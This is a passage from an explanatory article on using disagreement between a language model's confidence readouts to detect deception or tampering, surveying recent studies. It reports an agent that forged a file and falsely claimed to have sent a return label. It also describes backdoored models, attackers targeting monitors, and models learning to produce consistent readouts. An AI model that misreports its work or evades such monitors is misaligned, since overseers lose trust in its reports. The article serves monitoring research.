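# Comparing a Language Model's Confidence Signals to Detect Tampering and Deception

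## Four readouts of a model's confidence and the case for comparing them

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use these models as chatbots, search assistants and, increasingly, agents that carry out tasks. Their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones, so researchers have developed procedures, called readouts, that give a numerical estimate of the model's confidence in an answer.

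Four readouts of a language model's confidence are in wide use. Token probability comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. Stated confidence is the confidence level the model outputs when asked for one. Sampling consistency is how closely repeated answers to the same question agree in meaning. A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's internal state. Most of these began as ways to catch honest mistakes. Another proposed use is to compare several readouts of the same answer and treat a mismatch as evidence that the model is deceiving its user or that someone has tampered with the model. Whether this can work depends heavily on what each readout measures.

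### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often three or four characters long. At each step, the network passes all the tokens so far through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, and the network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Sampling can produce different answers to the same question.

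Generating an answer therefore produces text, a probability for each token and many activations. The provider of a commercial model may share only the text.

### Token probability

Suppose an answer has k tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, but it shrinks as the answer grows: at 0.95 per token, ten tokens come to 0.60 and a hundred tokens to 0.006. Averaging removes most of that effect, and there are two common averages:

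arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how confidence and deception relate, uses the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a length correction that amounts to the geometric mean, which is the reciprocal of perplexity, a measure that many papers report instead. The choice matters when only one token is uncertain. If four tokens in a five-token answer have probability 0.99 and the fifth, a year, has 0.20, the arithmetic mean is 0.83, the geometric mean 0.72 and the plain product 0.19. Asad and colleagues normally average over the whole response, including the reasoning and the model's own confidence reports, so one doubtful year would barely lower the average.

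This readout requires no computation beyond generating the answer, provided that the model's owner exposes the probabilities. Its weakness is that it measures how predictable the wording was. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compare five kinds of estimator in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* and stress that two phrasings of the same claim get different probabilities. Shorinwa and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an early token is wrong but every later token follows naturally from it, so the average probability is high.

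### Stated confidence and P(True)

The simplest way to read a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model can be asked for a percentage, a word such as "certain", or a choice from a scale. This requires only the ability to send text and read the reply, and it adds a few tokens.

The question determines what the model's reply measures. Asad and colleagues distinguish two questions that people usually conflate. A belief report is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. A commitment report is its estimate of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true. Both reports use ten ordered categories, which the researchers convert to numbers between 0 and 1, and the gap between them is commitment minus belief. The two numbers should be roughly equal for a sincere speaker, but a liar can have a good defence for something he thinks is false.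 The reply to a single "how confident are you?" may therefore reflect belief, commitment or a blend of the two.

Stated confidence also varies little. Shorinwa and colleagues report that the percentages mostly fall between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Of the 15,000 replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, so a reading of 95% from such a model carries very little information.

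P(True) is a variant that avoids the pile-up of round numbers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own answer, asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of the token for (A) without waiting for the model to write anything. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) gives a normalised form, which discards whatever probability went to other tokens:

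P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If (A) gets a probability of 0.60 and (B) gets 0.20, P(True) is 0.75. The method needs one more short call and access to that token's probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, the score was near 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated, meaning it did not match how often the answers were right. Adding examples helped, as did showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question.

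### Sampling consistency

Ask the same question n times and sort the answers into groups. Each group's share q is the number of answers in it divided by n, and the majority share is the largest q. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, compute such shares with n = 10. The majority share ignores what the remaining answers do, and entropy takes them into account:

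entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₘ ln qₘ)

for m groups. Ten identical answers give 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33, and five to five gives 0.69. If five answers agree and the other five all differ from one another, the majority share is still 0.5 but the entropy is 1.50.

Semantic entropy applies this formula to groups of answers with the same meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group two answers together if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Their full version weights each answer by its token probabilities. A discrete version only counts answers, so it needs only their text, and it performs about as well. The grouping step can also make mistakes. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998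 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question.

Ghosh and colleagues estimate that sampling consistency takes about ten times the computation of a single answer. It measures how stable the answer is across random draws. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one draw to the next, and does not address a model that is consistently wrong or that lies in pursuit of a reward. This is a problem for using sampling consistency on its own to detect deception.

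### Probes

A linear probe takes the activations h₁ to h_d at one layer and one position in the text, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The function 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a probability. Training sets the weights and the constant so that the scores separate labelled examples, such as true statements from false ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, keeps the language model frozen and trains only the probe's parameters. A probe takes almost no compute to run. It can also be easy to build. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that a simple average direction in the activations came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic probe trained on fifty examples.

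The larger obstacle is that providers of closed models rarely release activations. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of misleading reports by AI agents, partly gets around this by running transcripts from Google's closed Gemini models through an open model and probing the open model's activations. The resulting score describes how the open model processes the text, which may differ from what happened inside the Gemini model that wrote it.

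What a probe measures depends on its labels. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, fits the same kind of classifier to whether sentences are grammatical rather than true. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, Mahaut and colleagues to predict whether a statement is true, and Zhang and colleagues to predict deceptive reports, so a low score means something different in each case. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that even with the right labels, a probe can learn the task itself without revealing what the network encodes. Ghosh and colleagues had a similar problem. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Mahaut and colleagues found trained probes the most reliable of their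 five methods, but when probes trained on one set of facts were tested on another, their scores fell by 0.15 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Readout | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the output tokens | None | How predictable the wording was |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | The model's reply to one particular question about certainty |
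| P(True) | Probability of one token | One short call | How far the model favours "true" over "false" for a fixed answer |
| Sampling consistency | Text only | About ten answers in place of one, plus the grouping | How stable the answer's meaning is across random draws |
| Probe | Activations, and labelled examples for training | Almost none once trained | Whatever distinction the training labels drew |

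### Deception, tampering and honest error

An honest error is a false answer with no sign that the model treats it as false. A model deceives when it misleads someone by asserting something that other evidence shows it treats as false. Zhang and colleagues look for that evidence in execution logs. In one of their tasks, an agent had to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, which is an honest failure. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The deceptive run got the higher score for completing the task. Asad and colleagues instead use a second model, which is given the reasoning, the answer, and the correct answer, and flags a response only when it finds an attempt to mislead.

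In tampering, someone other than the model's user or overseer alters the model's input, weights or output so that its answer or confidence is misleading. Deception and the different kinds of tampering affect different parts of the system.

A model may deceive because whoever deployed it instructed it to, or because it learned to during training. In either case, nobody has altered anything between the question and the answer. The deception might still be detectable if the activations, or a belief report, contain some trace of the truth that the answer leaves out.

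An outsider may instead alter the input or the output. The input is everything the model reads, including retrieved documents and the results of software tools. Zhang and colleagues changed tool responses in some of their test conditions, and an attacker could do the same. A forged document is a hard case because the model may accept it as true. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to predict whether a model knows the answer to a question. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the prediction rose from 18% to 78% when the input included a relevant encyclopedia article. That rise is appropriate if the article is genuine, but a forged article could presumably produce the same rise, and several readouts would then agree on a falsehood. Altered output is easier to reason about. If someone edits the text after the model has written it, the user sees a false answer or a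 false percentage, while the probabilities and activations on the model's server still correspond to the original text.

Finally, an outsider may alter the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. The usual example is a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Asad and colleagues tested published backdoored models that answer yes-or-no questions falsely if the message contains an irrelevant cue, such as an informal greeting. Changing the weights changes the activations, so a probe trained on the clean model may no longer measure what it used to.

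### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy as a detector of wrong answers and found an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings.

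*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that if the good cases come from easy questions and the bad ones from hard questions, a detector can reach a high AUROC partly by recognising difficulty. Comparing two answers to the same question removes that shortcut.

AUROC also doesn't show how many deceptive runs a detector catches at a false-alarm rate (the share of good cases that set off the alarm) that an operator would accept. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. It caught 7 of the 37 with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, 21 at 2%, and all of them at 5%. Those percentages apply to single turns, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. If alarms on different turns were independent, a clean run of that length would raise at least one about 15% of the time even at the 1% setting.

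Rare events make this worse. If 100 of 10,000 answers involve tampering, a detector that catches 19% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate raises 19 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

### Why look at more than one readout

The readouts miss different errors. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them from sample to sample and whether it gives their tokens high probability. Checking token probabilities misses a wrong answer that changes with every sample but always has high token probability, which sampling would catch. If the model instead repeats the same wrong answer every time with low token probability, sampling misses the error and the probabilities reveal it.

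There is also evidence that the readouts are not fully redundant. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used stated confidence and token probability to predict the verdict a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would give when asked to check its own answer. Stated confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.703 and token probability alone reached 0.750, while the two together reached 0.812. Because the target was the model's own verdict, the gain is little direct evidence that combining them better predicts whether an answer is true.

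In Chauhan's scheme, though, neither check catches wrong answers that are both repeated and highly probable, and he puts lies in that group, along with memorised misconceptions. On questions that have no answer, the best scores from either family ranged from 0.48 to 0.59, barely different from guessing. Comparing token probability with sampling consistency is therefore unlikely to detect deception. Any mismatch would probably have to involve a belief report or a probe.

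### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a model what year two countries signed a treaty, and the model gives a year. The answer's token probability is 0.92, and nine of ten sampled answers agree with it. When asked how likely the answer is to be true, the model says 95%. But a probe trained to separate true from false statements gives the answer a score of 0.20.

A reviewer who saw only the token probability, only the ten samples or only the 95% would accept the answer, while one who saw only the probe would reject it. Ordinary ignorance does not explain this combination well, since a model that was guessing would be more likely to scatter its answers. Something, such as an instruction, a document in the input or a backdoor, may be making the model firmly and repeatedly assert a claim that its activations mark as false. Alternatively, the probe may be wrong, perhaps because its training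 data included no questions about treaties.

How alarming is the gap? Subtracting 0.20 from 0.95 does not answer that, because the two scales have different habits. A disagreement score first puts the readouts on a common scale, for instance by measuring how far each lies from its own average on clean answers, in standard deviations. Say that on clean factual questions this model's stated confidence averages 93% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the probe averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The stated confidence is then half a standard deviation above normal and the probe four below, a gap of 4.5. With a noisier probe whose standard deviation was 0.30, the gap would be 2.5. The same four readings can be startling or fairly routine, depending on the baseline. (Stated confidence bunches near its maximum, so tables for the bell curve would misjudge how rare such a gap is.)

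A follow-up test from Asad and colleagues could narrow the causes. They show the model its finished answer in a new conversation, without the original instruction, and ask again how likely the answer is to be true. If the 95% dropped sharply, that would point to something in the original context. If it didn't, the remaining explanations would include altered weights, a sincere mistake and a bad probe.

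### The argument in four premises

The proposal relies on people trusting that when the readouts disagree, something has interfered. That inference holds only if four things are true.

1. Without interference, the readouts track one another well enough to give a baseline.
2. Interference moves some readouts and leaves others where they were.
3. An observer can tell the resulting gap from gaps with ordinary causes.
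4. An attacker cannot move all the readouts together.

If the first premise fails, a gap between readouts is not unusual. This premise already looks doubtful for some pairs. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and their probe. If the second fails, tampering and deception go undetected because the readouts still agree. The third can fail even when the first two hold, because a vague question or an unfamiliar topic can also make the readouts disagree, and honest cases are usually far more common than hostile ones.

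The fourth premise matters most against an adaptive adversary, an attacker who knows which checks are in use and targets them. The other three premises would be enough against an attacker who doesn't know or care about the checks. A deceptive model raises a related worry even without an outside attacker, because training that rewards calm and consistent readouts might teach the model to produce them.

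The first two premises are also in tension, because the proposal needs readouts that usually agree but fail in different ways. Readouts may agree in normal use because they share a source. Token probability and sampling consistency, for example, both draw on the model's output probabilities. Their agreement gives a steady baseline, but interference with those probabilities is likely to shift both. A probe and a belief report have less in common, so their disagreement would be more informative, but it could also arise without tampering or deception.

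## How far the readouts agree when nobody interferes

How large a gap between two readouts is normal depends on how closely they move together on clean answers. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be their correlation, which is 1 when one rises in exact step with the other and 0 when they are unrelated. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of

√(2 − 2r)

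The standard deviation of the gap between the two readouts is 0.58 at r = 0.83 and 1.35 at r = 0.086. The latter is only slightly below the 1.41 for two unrelated readouts. The treaty example's gap of 4.5 would be almost eight standard deviations from normal in the first case and a little over three in the second.

Both correlations come from the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, and both describe stated confidence and a probe on the same models. They differ in whether the researchers calibrated the numbers first. (They are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the numbers, so the formula is a rough guide.)

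### Three readouts on five models

The researchers pre-registered the audit, fixing their hypotheses and pass marks before running it. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including two versions of the largest: a base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and an instruction-tuned one. Three of the six question sets test recall of well-known facts, obscure facts, and answers to SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions. The other three cover school arithmetic, easier competition mathematics and harder competition mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set has 500 questions.

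The audit compares stated confidence, sampling consistency over ten answers, and a probe that reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts writing. The probe agreed moderately with sampling consistency in most combinations, partly because the researchers trained it to predict disagreement among the ten answers. They did not train it to predict stated confidence.

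The correlation is only 0.086 largely because stated confidence hardly varied. This lack of variation also makes it pointless to compare stated confidence with the probe score. If stated confidence is 95% for every answer, subtracting the probe score from it only reverses the order of the scores, so the gap flags exactly the answers that the probe alone would have flagged.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. They had set 0.60 as the lowest correlation that would count as agreement. The number and the labels correlated at 0.126, the labels and the choice at 0.247, and the number and the choice at −0.069.

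The strangest disagreement is in the last pair, between the probability a model states and its choice to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had put that chance at 90% or more. At least one of the two readouts is therefore a poor guide to what the model treats as likely.

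The audit did not support a further hypothesis, that mismatches between stated confidence and the other readouts would fall into stable types, tied to features of the question and recurring across models and tasks. Such types would have helped the proposal a great deal, because an overseer could learn the ordinary ones and disregard them. Among 831 questions with all three readouts, 90 had low stated confidence and high sampling consistency, and 9 showed the reverse. All 90 came from two of the combinations and all 9 from a single one. The ten-to-one ratio resulted largely from the 0.5 cutoff, which calibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded.

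The researchers then replaced the types with the difference between stated confidence and sampling consistency. This difference averaged close to zero, and neither the question's length nor the presence of a year, other digits or several named entities predicted it. The test was limited to one model family, and only 9 of the 30 combinations had usable values for all three readouts. Still, it gives no reason to think that a catalogue of normal disagreements from one model would work for another.

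### Why calibration raised the correlation to 0.83

Calibrating a readout replaces each raw value with the share of answers that were correct at that value. When Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the readouts separately for each combination of model and question set, the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

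For example, suppose a model states either 94% or 96% confidence in every answer, and gets 80% of an easy set right but only 20% of a hard set. Calibration on each set maps a stated 94% to 79% on the easy set and 19% on the hard one, and it adjusts the probe's scores in the same way.

| Question | Raw stated confidence | Calibrated stated confidence | Calibrated probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 94% | 79% | 78% |
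| Easy 2 | 96% | 81% | 78% |
| Easy 3 | 94% | 79% | 82% |
| Easy 4 | 96% | 81% | 82% |
| Hard 1 | 94% | 19% | 18% |
| Hard 2 | 96% | 21% | 18% |
| Hard 3 | 94% | 19% | 22% |
| Hard 4 | 96% | 21% | 22% |

The two calibrated columns have a correlation of exactly zero within each set. Their rank correlation over all eight questions is 0.80, because every easy question ranks above every hard one in both columns. The answer key supplied the information about difficulty that produced this correlation, which doesn't help someone judge a single suspicious answer.

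Averaging over groups of answers can also make the readouts agree more closely. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to their answers and compared these labels with token probability. The rank correlations over individual answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. The researchers then sorted the answers by token probability into ten groups and correlated the group averages. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.95 for six of the eight model-and-dataset pairs, but only 0.12 and 0.48 for the other two. The group averages show a trend, but a detector has to judge single answers, so the correlations over individual answers are more relevant to it.

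Difficulty also varies within a question set, and readouts can agree just because they all vary with it. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured a mathematics problem's difficulty by the share of other models that got it wrong. Semantic entropy correlated with this measure at about 0.51 on two benchmarks, but the average entropy of the model's token probabilities did so at only about 0.25. If these two readouts had only difficulty in common, they would correlate with each other at roughly 0.51 × 0.25, or 0.13, which is as high as some correlations researchers have found between readouts.

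Probes also rely on question difficulty. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct. On the Qwen3-14B model, it reached an AUROC of about 0.95 over all answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 0.65 when separating right from wrong answers to the same question. The probe mostly identified which questions the model could answer.

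### Stated confidence against token probability

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *AgentDecept*) reports the widest comparison, covering 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight multiple-choice tasks, the researchers compared the confidence each model stated, from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave to the option it chose. The average correlation was 0.135 across individual questions. It was 0.483 when the researchers averaged the results for each combination of task, model and prompt into one point.

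Instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as chatbots, had an average correlation of 0.172, against 0.118 for base models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Their stated confidence was also further from both their token probability and their actual accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trace much of the pattern to how spread out the stated numbers are. When a model's replies cluster near the top of the scale, many different internal states produce the same reply. A wider spread went with higher correlation but also with larger gaps between the two readouts, so training a model to vary its numbers would not by itself produce a baseline in which the readouts agree closely.

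Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks placed before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probability. Telling the models to report the probabilities from the final layer did not significantly strengthen that link. In instruction-tuned models, asking for a confidence level did not significantly change the token probabilities. This result is better for the proposal, since taking one readout need not disturb the other.

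The two readouts correlate weakly and also differ in average level. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reported average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability. A disagreement score subtracts any constant offset, but the offset between stated confidence and a probe is far from constant.

Xi and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and the share of answers that are right. On TriviaQA, the error was 0.178 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and 0.015 for the probe. On SimpleQA, where the model was right about 7% of the time, the errors were 0.661 and 0.075, respectively. Since the errors in stated confidence were mostly overconfidence, the usual gap between the two readouts must have been near 0.2 on TriviaQA and 0.6 or more on SimpleQA. A monitor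 that used the TriviaQA gap as its baseline would therefore flag ordinary SimpleQA answers.

### Why some studies find stated confidence useful

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) got contrary results in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a small study of two recent commercial models. They put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and kept 99 after checking the answer key. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790, respectively. In the audit of Qwen2.5 models, sampling consistency was instead about twice as good as stated confidence at separating questions by how often the model got them right.

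The number of samples probably explains some of this. Three samples allow only four scores (none, one, two or all agree), whereas the audit drew ten. The models' mistakes were also unusually stable. All three extra samples repeated the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, though with so few errors, a couple of questions could shift these figures noticeably. Meyer and colleagues compared each readout with the truth but never with the other, so both could have a good AUROC without agreeing on individual answers.

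Several studies have used TriviaQA, so we can compare them while holding the type of question roughly fixed. Among them, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studies a small Gemma model, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger one.

| Model | Study | How the model gave its confidence | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
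|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Cacioli | A percentage after a brief instruction | 0.554 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Xi and colleagues | A number from 1 to 100, after reasoning | 0.669 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Kumaran and colleagues | A category, without reasoning | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | Xi and colleagues | A number from 1 to 100, after reasoning | 0.825 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Meyer and colleagues | A number alongside the answer | 0.937 |
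| DeepSeek Flash | Meyer and colleagues | A number alongside the answer | 0.956 |

More capable models generally do better here, but size alone does not determine the ranking, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model does better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. This may be because Qwen wrote out its reasoning first, while Gemma was told not to. But Ministral also reasoned first and did worse than Gemma. The studies differed in both the model and the way of asking, so we cannot separate the two effects from this table.

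Even when a model's stated confidence predicts correctness well, it may not track the other readouts. In the 30-model comparison, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability tended to rise with model size among base models, but it stayed flat or fell among instruction-tuned models. Correlations were higher on easier tasks in 30 of 45 combinations of model and prompt, though the average effect was small and could have been zero.

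Meyer and colleagues found milder instability across ways of asking than the Qwen2.5 audit did. They kept each answer fixed, reworded the request for the probability that it was correct, and also asked for the probability that it was wrong. The score moved by between 0.043 and 0.084 on average. These averages aren't directly comparable with the audit's near-zero correlations, because small shifts can eliminate a rank correlation when scores bunch near the top. For example, if one answer goes from 96% to 98% and another from 98% to 96%, each moves two points but their order reverses. The audit's formats also differed from one another more than paraphrases do.

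Even small shifts in confidence can move an answer across a monitor's threshold. At a cutoff of 0.8, rewording the confidence question changed the verdict on 4% to 9% of the answers. An overseer would have to settle on the exact wording before collecting a baseline, and collect a new baseline whenever the wording changed.

### How a model computes its stated confidence

If stated confidence tracks token probability so loosely, it could be mostly noise or could draw on something else. Kumaran and colleagues studied the internals of Gemma 3 27B to find out which. They had the model answer a question, then put the question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating. Their experiments support the following sequence.

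1. As the model processes the answer, the activations at the answer's tokens carry information about how well it fits the question.
2. At the line break just after the answer, the network's middle layers collect this information and store a summary of it.
3. When the model reaches the point where it must give a rating, somewhat later layers retrieve the summary.
4. The final layer turns it into a word or a number.

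The evidence comes from interventions on the activations. The researchers found a direction in activation space that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Pushing the activations along this direction at the line break raised or lowered the rating, but the same push one token later had no effect. They then replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, which lowered confidence to the lowest category. Restoring only the original activation at the line break recovered part of the confidence.

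The line break could still hold either a confidence level or just a record of the answer. To check, the researchers moved the stored activation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer in the text had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence cases had no such effect.

Finally, they cut the connections that let one position in the text draw on another. With a short prompt, cutting the link between the rating position and the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Cutting the rating position off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control cut did. The rating therefore seems to depend more on the stored summary than on information taken directly from the answer. A model also processes text from left to right, so it forms the summary at the line break before it reaches any request for a rating.

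The summary contains more information than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, equivalent to a correlation of 0.32, while a linear probe on the stored activation explained 38%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this with behavioural evidence from four models, in which stated confidence and token-based confidence each helped predict when the model would decline to answer, partly independently of the other.

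This helps the proposal because stated confidence gives something like a second assessment of the answer, so noise isn't the only reason it correlates weakly with token probability. The drawback is that a probe placed at the line break would read the same summary that stated confidence draws on, so anything that corrupted the summary would probably change both readouts.

The interventions had partial effects, and Kumaran and colleagues regard stored confidence as the main route rather than the only one. Most of the pattern held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral, but scrambling the line break did little in Magistral, which seemed to keep the information in several places. The stored-summary explanation also has to be consistent with the audit's finding that small models give unrelated replies to different confidence questions. Perhaps the summary is stable but each format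 converts it differently into a number, a label or a decision to pass, though neither study tested this.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared two linear probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other to predict its stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so they were nearly at right angles.

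This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because almost any two randomly chosen directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly at right angles. It rules out a shared direction, but the two probes' scores could still rise and fall together, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes. Miao and Ungar partly address this by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity, which were about as far apart as random sets of the same size. The cosine between directions still doesn't measure the correlation between the two scores.

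The result again depended on how the model was asked for its confidence. The researchers also computed a simpler pair of directions, one for stated confidence and one for accuracy, each the difference between the average activations of high and low cases. The cosine between the two reached +0.26 when they asked only for confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when they asked the model to give its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, so activations typical of high stated confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy. Miao and Ungar suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of confidence.

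Miao and Ungar's finding is consistent with the stored summary in Gemma, because the two studies concern different moments. Miao and Ungar read the activations at the end of the prompt, and even in their combined prompt, the model had to give its rating before the solution. It was therefore predicting its own success without a finished answer to assess. A disagreement score that combines ratings given before and after the answer would mix two different quantities.

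An accurate probe can also fail to agree with stated confidence in the final answer if its training labels concern something else. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put a wrong intermediate result into chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect it. The probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.98 in all five model variants, but were close to chance at predicting whether the mistake would lead to a wrong final answer. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two values, and answers at both had similar error rates.

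### Training one readout to match another

If the readouts do not agree on their own, developers can train a model to make them agree. Xi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each training question, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with a number from another readout, and trained a model on the edited answers. In one version, the number was the share of samples that gave the same answer, which trains the model to state confidence that matches sampling consistency. In another, it was the score from a correctness probe.

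Both versions gave much steadier numbers. Qwen3-14B's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.178 to 0.063 with sampling as the teacher and to 0.024 with the probe. Its average error on three other question sets fell from 0.542 to 0.236 with sampling and to 0.113 with the probe. The same training without the overwriting left that average at 0.522.

A gentler method changes activations instead of weights. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to choose a target for each question, then adjusted the activations until the model's stated confidence matched it. This cut the calibration error on mathematics problems from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for one Mistral model.

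Such training can easily go wrong, as Cacioli's attempt on Gemma 3 4B shows. He drew ten samples per question and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct. He calls this self-consistency, but it depends on the answer key, so ten identical wrong answers count as zero. The pre-registered version used only questions on which the most common answer was right, so nearly all its targets were high, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second version, designed after that failure, used all the questions and reached 0.774. However, the model then stated 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy on TriviaQA dropped by 7.5 points.

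Training of this kind would help with the first premise. If stated confidence follows sampling consistency, the gap on clean answers should be smaller and more regular, so a large gap would stand out. But the trained readout also reproduces the errors in the signal it was trained on. On 13.4% of questions, the share of agreeing samples was far below the probe's average score and underestimated the model's accuracy by 0.38, and the model trained on sample shares also underestimated its accuracy on these questions.

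The reverse mistake is more dangerous for a monitor. If nine of ten samples repeat the same falsehood, the training teaches the model to state about 90% confidence. An untrained model might have stated 60% because of something in its stored summary, and the gap between 60% and 90% would have revealed that doubt. Training the model to match the probe's confidence instead does not remove the problem. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option however Xi and colleagues ordered the choices, every readout they compared had an average confidence between 0.65 and 0.89, including 0.67 for the probe.

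The trained readout predicts the share of agreeing samples from a single pass, without drawing any samples. Interference could therefore still make the two differ if it made the samples agree less but left the prediction unchanged. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Cacioli tested their trained models under interference.

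## Why readouts disagree, and when a disagreement should raise an alarm

The readouts often disagree on answers that involve no tampering or deception, so an overseer who finds a disagreement has to consider other causes. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) proposed an early classification of causes. They compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the scores of probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

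### Three kinds of mismatch between a probe and an answer

In one example, the model is asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, but the probe puts the chance that "yes" is correct at only 0.1. Liu and colleagues label a mismatch "deception" when, as here, the model's answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They use quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends to mislead.

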